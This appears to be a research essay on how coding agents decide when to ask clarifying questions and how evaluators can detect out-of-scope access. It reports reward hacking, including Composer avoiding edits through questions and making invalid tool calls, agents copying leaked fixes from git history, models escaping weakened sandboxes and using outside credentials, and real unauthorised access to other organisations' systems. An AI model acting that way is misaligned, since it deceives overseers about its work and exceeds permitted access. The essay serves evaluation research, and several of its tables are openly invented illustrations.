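If an explorer's list may be incomplete, a solver can search the repository for whatever is missing. But if only the user knows the missing fact, such as which of two file formats a client expects, the agent has to ask or guess. Asking takes more time and effort than reading a file, because a person has to stop, understand the question and reply, and the agent may wait hours for the answer.

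Agents can often find the answer in the project. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first request omitted a requirement that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. In one example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries payments. The request logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the user wouldn't reveal this, because the user doesn't know it.

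An agent can also learn what to ask by reading. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent can resolve only by asking. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. An agent that asks all its questions before it looks at anything would miss most of what it needs to ask.

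### When the answer would change the code

Suppose a user asks an agent to make the table export skip empty rows. "Empty" could mean that every cell is blank, or only that the first cell is. The agent assigns a 70% probability to the first meaning. Code written for the intended meaning passes 90% of the time, and code written for the wrong one always fails.

| Question | Would the answer change the code? | Gain from asking |
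|---|---|---|
| Which rows count as empty? | Yes | 0.90 − 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.27 |
| Which program do you open the exports in? | No, the code is the same either way | 0 |
| Should the file keep its header row? | Yes, but an existing test already requires the header | 0 once the agent has read the test |

The gain is the value of information before subtracting the value of the user's time. If that time is worth 0.05 per question, the first question is worth asking and the others aren't. An agent more than about 94% sure of the meaning shouldn't ask, because the gain would fall below 0.05. If the user had only an even chance of being able to answer, the gain from the first question would halve to 0.135. These figures leave out the time a user spends finding and correcting a wrong guess, and including it would strengthen the case for asking.

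### Which missing facts matter most

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to measure these gains on real bug reports. They sorted the information missing from 112 unclear reports into six categories, then had GPT-5 rewrite reports from SWE-bench Verified to leave out one or more of those categories. An agent solved 23.7% of 700 tasks when given the incomplete reports and 43.8% when given the full ones.

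They estimated how much each category mattered using its Shapley value, which is the average amount the category adds to the success a statistical model predicts, taken across all combinations of the other categories. Information about the error, such as a stack trace, had the highest value at 0.183. Details of how to implement the fix came second at 0.098, and a description of the expected behaviour had 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

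The paper also argues that the facts users most often leave out aren't the most valuable ones, but its text and table give conflicting figures. According to the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the unclear reports and error information from 33%. In the table, the two percentages are swapped. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable category and the one most often missing, and much of the supposed mismatch disappears.

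A clarifying question helps only if the user can answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a judge model count a question as answerable if the incomplete report lacked the answer but the full report contained it. Answerable questions tended to ask for something concrete, such as a stack trace, an exact version number, a ten-line script or the output of a command. Unanswerable ones asked about internal workings, such as the order in which a server's components run. The test probably rejects some good questions, since a real user could run a command whose output the full report didn't include.

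### Training a model to ask fewer, better questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write questions for a separate coding agent. Running the coding agent to score every set of questions would have cost too much, so they built a reward from four properties of the questions:

reward = 0.25 × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

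Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer. Diversity is the share that are neither generic nor near-copies of one another, and answerability is the share that the full report answers. Relevance is the average weight of the categories the questions address, where each category's weight is proportional to its Shapley value. A set of questions that fails an early check gets no credit for the later ones. Since every term is a proportion or an average, adding a weak question lowers the reward.

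The researchers tested the model on 250 incomplete reports. GPT-5, with access to the full report, played the user.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| CLARITI after supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| None needed, full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

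CLARITI recovered three quarters of the loss caused by the missing information. It led GPT-5 by only three tasks, so the better evidence for the method is that it did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. About 26.4% of its questions to the user concerned the error, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. Still, nearly two of its three questions per task either had no answer in the full report or repeated something the user had already written.

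Removing the relevance term lowered success to 32.0%, and removing the answerability term lowered it to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the second drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's context. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34% in that version, which seems too small a change to explain a 12-point drop. Repeating the training would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

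### How Composer learned to avoid risky edits

Unlike CLARITI, which only writes questions, an agent that also writes the code can ask a question to avoid being judged on its code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this happening at Cursor, whose Composer model had also learned to read more files during training.

Cursor trains its Composer model partly on real use. It converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and releases it again, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Part of the reward was based on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written.

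A made-up example shows why this worked. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking is better. If the answer raises that chance to 80%, the expected reward rises to 0.6, and the agent should edit. If the reward still favours asking after a useful answer, the agent can keep asking and never make the edit.

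Cursor found this fault in its own reward. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and say that editing rates would have fallen steeply if left alone. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour. The company doesn't describe the quirk or the change, or report how many of the questions were useful. Because Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, a count of questions alone could have made the fault look like an improvement.

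Composer had exploited a similar gap before. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Penalizing burdensome questions is one way to prevent such evasion. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to train an agent to find the functions that a bug fix must change. They deducted 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do research, and added 0.05 if every question was easy. Without these terms, the agent asked burdensome questions increasingly often during training. With the full reward, which also covered the user's stated preferences, the agent asked only easy questions in 76% of sessions, compared with 42% when it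 was rewarded for task success alone. Its accuracy in finding the functions was almost the same (56.3 against 56.8).

### Training without a user

Most of the coding runs described earlier, including those by Du and colleagues, had no user. Suppose the problem statement is ambiguous and one of eight attempts ends with a question. Nobody answers, the tests run on unchanged code, and the attempt earns 0. Two other attempts guess the meaning correctly and earn 1. The update makes guessing more likely and discourages asking as strongly as it discourages a wrong guess.

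A test-based reward can't teach an agent that asking helps if no attempt benefits from an answer. This happens when the agent never asks a question, or when the task statement is already complete and an answer can't improve the result.

Whether such training reduces asking is less certain, because no study covered here counts a coding agent's questions before and after reinforcement learning without a user. The closest evidence is about whether models decline unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on mathematics problems that all had answers. The training cut the rate at which the models declined unanswerable problems, in some cases by 80% or more. On one test set, none of the four declined more than 2% of the time after training.

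Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those raised the rate on the same set to between 73% and 90% for the three larger models, but barely helped the smallest one. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by a few points. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also trains on unanswerable questions, and rewards the model both for declining and for naming what is missing.

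*AbstentionBench* (2025) followed one family of models, Tülu, through its training stages. The models abstained less after reinforcement learning on mathematics and checkable instructions. But on requests with missing context, the sharp drop in abstention came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. This makes it plausible that training without a user reduces asking, but the evidence is indirect, because declining a mathematics problem ends the task, while asking the user a question is a step towards finishing it.

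Adding a user to training and rewarding good questions can help when an agent fails because it doesn't ask them. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of gaps covered. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports no such benefit from similar bonuses. Its agent already asked in 76% of the cases where an identifier was missing, and those gaps explained only about one point of a 12.7-point loss.

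### Scoring missed and needless questions

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, removed a goal or a technical requirement from 750 programming problems, or made a term vague, which gave 2,250 ambiguous requests. One of their scores is the share of missing requirements that the agent recovers. Another is the average turn on which it recovers them. The average ignores requirements the agent never asks about, so Aider with GPT-5 looks faster than Claude Opus 4.1 (1.58 turns against 1.90) although it recovered 40% of them and Claude recovered 93%. A combined score, efficiency-adjusted recall, corrects this:

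EAR = (1 / number of missing requirements) × sum of 1 / log₂(turn + 1)

The sum covers only the recovered requirements. A requirement counts as 1 if it is recovered on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third.

*ClarEval* can't show whether an agent asks when it shouldn't, because every request is ambiguous and the instructions encourage questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 419 incomplete problems and 80 complete ones from *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It defines precision as the share of all questions, including those on complete problems, that recover something missing, and recall as the share of missing facts that the agent asks about. It also uses the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), which applies the same discount as EAR but divides by the best possible score for the number of turns the agent used.

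Suppose a request lacks three facts, and each agent asks one question per turn.

| Agent's questions | Recall | Precision | EAR | TKQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One useful, then stops | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| One needless, then three useful | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Three useful, then one needless | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The agent that missed two facts still gets a perfect TKQR score, and a needless question at the end changes neither TKQR nor EAR. An evaluator should therefore report recall and precision alongside either metric.

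CONTRA, a method for choosing questions, automates the check in the empty-rows example. It writes two plausible answers to each candidate question and three programs for each answer, then runs all six programs on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, the programs for one answer consistently give different results from the programs for the other. With GPT-5-mini, removing this check lowered precision from 36% to 28% and raised recall from 35% to 39%.

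With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, CONTRA and Claude Code each asked questions on 5% of the problems that were already complete, while OpenHands asked on 32.5%. CONTRA recovered 21% of the missing facts, and the other two recovered 6% and 8%. But better questions barely improved the finished code. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% of programs passed with CONTRA, compared with 56.1% when the agent decided for itself whether to ask.

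### Scoring badly timed questions

Both benchmarks count turns of conversation before the agent writes its program, so they can't detect a question that comes after an hour of wasted work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such delays by giving agents the missing information at set points, whether or not they had asked. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tool-use tasks.

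| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| After 10% of the usual number of actions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The samples are small, with at most 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information. On coding tasks, a missing constraint supplied 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, which contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. When agents could choose to ask questions on a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The questions came, on average, about halfway through.

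### A test with paired requests

An evaluator can test for missed, needless and late questions together by giving the agent complete and incomplete versions of the same request.

1. Choose tasks with reliable tests and complete requests. Delete one requirement from each without adding anything.
2. Check that the deletion matters by writing code for two plausible readings and confirming that the results differ.
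3. Make two incomplete versions. In one, a file in the project still contains the answer. In the other, only the user knows it.
4. Provide a question tool that returns the deleted fact when the agent asks for it and "I don't know" otherwise. Don't tell the agent to ask more or less than it normally would.
5. Run each checkpoint several times on every version, in the same harness. Record each question, whether it addressed the deleted fact, and how many edits came before it. Count questions in the final reply too.
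6. Run the incomplete versions again without the question tool, to find out how often the agent succeeds by guessing.

These invented results show how the share of attempts with a question could change during training.

| Checkpoint | Complete request | Answer in the project | Only the user knows | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 50% | Somewhat selective |
| After training, case A | 5% | 5% | 10% | Guesses instead of asking |
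| After training, case B | 60% | 65% | 80% | Asks by default |
| After training, case C | 5% | 10% | 85% | Asks when it needs to |

Cases B and C have similar rates in the last version, and only the complete requests reveal that B's questions are mostly a habit. A low rate in case A could also mean that the agent guesses well, so the evaluator should compare success as well:

share of loss recovered = (success with questions − success without) / (success with complete request − success without)

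By this measure, CLARITI's 75% is high. On Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, agents almost never succeeded without asking questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of these tasks with complete information and 39.3% when it had to ask, so it recovered a little over 40% of the loss. On their software tasks, it solved 69.1% with complete information and 9.4% when it had to ask.

If an agent recovers little, the evaluator can supply the deleted fact before the first edit without being asked. A large rise in success would mean the agent could use the answer but didn't ask for it in time. If success stays low, more questions wouldn't have helped.

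## Checking whether an agent looks beyond what it is permitted to see

Users choose what to share when they answer an agent's question, but an agent that looks for itself may open something nobody meant it to see, such as a customer's records or the solution to a test. Out-of-scope access means reading something the user or operator did not permit, even if it helps with the task. Gold contexts and search counts can't detect it, because they measure only how useful the information was.

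### Needed, helpful and permitted

An evaluator should make three separate judgements about each access. An access was needed if the agent could not have completed the task without it, helpful if it made success more likely, and permitted if the user or operator allowed it. The examples below use the bug that drops the last row of an exported table.

| What the agent reads | Needed? | Helped? | Permitted? |
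|---|---|---|---|
| `export.py`, which contains the fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `io/writer.py`, which also needs a change, but the agent overlooks the relevant line | Yes | No | Yes |
| A design note on the export code, which is clear enough without it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The project's licence file | No | No | Yes |
| A commit containing the accepted fix, after the user ruled out the project's history | No | Yes | No |
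| A customer's spreadsheet, the only file that reproduces the bug, in a folder the user ruled out | Yes | Yes | No |
| A colleague's private notes, which turn out to be irrelevant | No | No | No |

When the score is based on tests, copying the accepted fix counts as an ordinary success because the code passes. The spreadsheet is a harder case because the agent can't finish the task within its permissions. The agent should stop and report what it lacks, so the user can decide whether to grant access.

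Experiments can show whether a file was needed or helpful, but only the user's instructions and the operator's rules can show whether it was permitted. An agent may be able to open files it has no permission to read, and a file isn't forbidden just because the request doesn't mention it. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks with five requirements each, all of which an agent could work out from the project. The opening request never covered more than two of the five, and in 39% of the tasks it covered none. Some agents failed because they never opened the record that would have shown what was required. An evaluator should therefore label each source as allowed, forbidden or unstated, and count only the forbidden ones as clear violations.

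### An audit without denominators

Du and colleagues looked for shortcuts while developing LEGO-RL, their training system. Before they added defences, they found that agents read the repository's git history (its record of past changes) in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%.

They don't state whether these percentages refer to attempts or tasks, how many they examined, or which models and harnesses the figures cover. The 1.9% could mean one attempt in 53 or 190 in 10,000. The unit may also vary within the audit, since its 2.5% figure for graders that wrongly applied the reference fix is a share of inspected tasks.

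The missing explanation of the range matters more. The figures would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning encouraged agents to read the history if they did so in 4.6% of attempts at the start of training and 20.5% at the end, but they would not be evidence about training if they came from different harnesses or sets of projects.

Developers often read git history to find the change that introduced a bug, so an agent that reads it isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. Du and colleagues don't report how many of the agents that read the history found the fix there, or whether anyone had told them not to read it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a clearer case, in which Claude models examined git history to find the answers to a coding test.

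In their main runs, Du and colleagues reduced the commit history to a single commit while the agent worked and restored it for grading if necessary. A firewall that the agent couldn't change blocked downloads. The growth in file reading during those runs is therefore not evidence of out-of-scope access. These defences may not have stopped the agent from trying, so an evaluator could still count blocked downloads and attempts to find earlier commits.

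### Why an outcome-only reward favours a leaked answer

If a forbidden source contains the answer, a reward based only on the outcome treats reading it like reading any other useful source. Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times. Two attempts copy the fix from the version history, and the other six work from the code. Four of the eight pass, so each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

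| Approach | Passed | Failed | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the fix | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Works from the code | 2 | 4 | −0.33 |

The update makes copying more likely, even more so on tasks the agent can't yet solve. If seven attempts work from the code and fail while one copies the fix and passes, the copying attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38. Without the leak, all eight would have failed and the agent would have learned nothing from the task. If the agent eventually copies the fix every time, all the advantages are zero, so the reward does nothing to correct the habit. As with the licence file, the reward does little to discourage a forbidden read that doesn't affect the result.

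Leaks also inflate measured success rates. If an agent copies the fix in 20% of attempts and solves 40% of the rest, its overall success rate is 52%, which is 12 points higher than its rate on the attempts without copying. An evaluator who wants to know whether more reading improves an agent's work should exclude the attempts that copied the fix or close the leak first.

A developer could instead penalise forbidden reads that a monitor detects. In this example, copying raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 1, so the expected penalty has to exceed 0.6 to make copying the worse choice. If the monitor catches only half of the forbidden reads, the penalty for each detected read has to exceed 1.2. Even then, training could favour the kinds of forbidden reads that the monitor misses. Removing the answer from the environment, as Du and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

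### Anthropic's weakened sandboxes

Anthropic has tested what its models do when they can leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests that gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

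*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), describes the test conditions. Anthropic used 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. Useful files, credentials or simulated internet services were placed outside the sandboxes. The task descriptions added pressures such as urgency, but never told the model to leave the sandbox or authorised it to use anything outside. A second, secure sandbox protected real systems, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products.

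*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The other rows come from 杨's report, which distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation.

| What the model did | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
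| Reached outside the sandbox or tried to | 21% to 32% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 |
| Used credentials or files from outside | 39% for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 |
| Used something from outside without reasonable authorisation | 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, 0.6% to 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 |

The 21% to 32% figure is the most relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know where an agent looks, because it would count a model that listed a folder outside its sandbox and then left it alone. The 3.1% figure would leave that case out, so it shows that Mythos 5.2 rarely used what it found but doesn't measure how often it looked. Some of the gap between the two figures may come from failed attempts to leave the sandbox.

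If all these figures come from the same set of about 1,700 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used outside resources in about 53, Opus 5.5 in 56 and Mythos 5 in 663. The two newer models barely differ, but the drop from Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance.

When the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, the rate fell to about 2% or less. This suggests that unclear scope caused much of the behavior, so the original rates don't measure how often these models break an explicit rule. Two evaluations can also produce very different rates for the same model if only one states the scope.

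Anthropic also gave models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, and automatically checked each action before it ran. With both measures and the clearer prompt, 杨 reports that unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that these test rates don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

The newer models may also have behaved better partly because they recognised tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines a separate set of audits in which Anthropic checked the model's internal activity for signs that it thought it was being tested. A judge model linked such signs to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, for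 offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 is more careful when it suspects a test, the 3.1% figure is too low for situations where it doesn't.

This evidence doesn't show that reinforcement learning made Claude models look outside their sandboxes, and it may have made them less likely to do so. Anthropic hasn't established why the newer models do better, but its researchers suggest that supervised examples and reinforcement-learning environments that taught the models to respect boundaries may have contributed. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because successive releases can differ in much more than one stage of training.

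### Access to real systems

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and then accessed the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This access was out of scope whatever the models read there, but one incident can't show whether training made such access more likely.

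The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records, and it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The systems' owners had not permitted the access, but Claude had reason to think the systems weren't real. An evaluator should therefore record both what the owner allowed and what the agent had reason to believe.

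The review also shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. Anthropic found the first three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement-learning environments, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That rate is one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts may have offered no opportunity for such access. A more useful rate would count only attempts in which the agent could have reached something forbidden. The search also doesn't provide a count of milder cases, such as an agent reading a file it should have left alone.

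Anthropic reports one such case from external testing, in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside its environment. The company rated the case as low severity, but it is still relevant to the study of information gathering because severity measures the harm done, not whether the agent stayed within its permissions.

### Comparing checkpoints under a stated scope

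To find out whether reinforcement learning changes out-of-scope access, an evaluator would have to run the same scenarios on checkpoints from before and after training. The prompt should state exactly which files the agent may read and how to report that it lacks something. It should also describe what a forbidden folder contains, so that the agent can tell whether opening it would be useful. The evaluator then varies the folder's contents, using invented data inside a secure environment.

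| Forbidden folder | Permitted files | What reading the folder would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the fix | Enough to solve the task | The agent takes a shortcut it doesn't need |
| Contains the only copy of a necessary fact | Not enough | The agent puts finishing the task above the rule |
| Contains unrelated documents | Enough to solve the task | The agent explores regardless of the rule and the task |
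| Absent | Enough to solve the task | Not applicable; this version provides a baseline for success |

Suppose the earlier checkpoint opens the folder in 4% of attempts, whatever the folder contains. If the later checkpoint opens it in 20% of attempts when the folder holds the fix, but still in 4% when it holds unrelated documents, training has probably taught the agent to break the rule for useful information. If both rates rise to 20%, the agent has become less careful about scope in general, and if both fall to 1%, training has made it more careful. The evaluator should record separately whether the agent listed the folder, opened a file, used the contents, or stopped and reported the problem.

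Rates per turn matter here too, because the growth in turns in Du and colleagues' OpenHands run would raise a 4% rate per attempt to 7% even if the rate per turn stayed the same. Measuring rare behaviour also requires large samples. Distinguishing 4% from 8% takes about 550 attempts per checkpoint, and 1% from 2% about 2,300, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. Repeated attempts at a few scenarios are less informative than the same number spread over many.

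A change between checkpoints would not show which part of training caused it. To find out, a developer could train three copies of the same starting model on the same tasks: one by reinforcement with the fix visible in the history, one by reinforcement with the history hidden, and one by imitating successful attempts that did not use the history. If only the first copy became more likely to open forbidden folders in new projects, the leaked answers would be the likely cause. If both reinforcement-trained copies did, but not the third, the cause would more likely be a general effect of rewarding results.

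None of the results described here includes such a comparison. Du and colleagues' audit doesn't connect its rates to stages of training, the published Siren figures compare released models, and the incident reports describe cases without a comparison group. Part of the test can already be run with Du and colleagues' released models and the public model they were trained from. Running them under a stated scope would show whether training with the history hidden changed how often the agent looks outside that scope. Measuring the effect of a leak would require a new training run with the history exposed.
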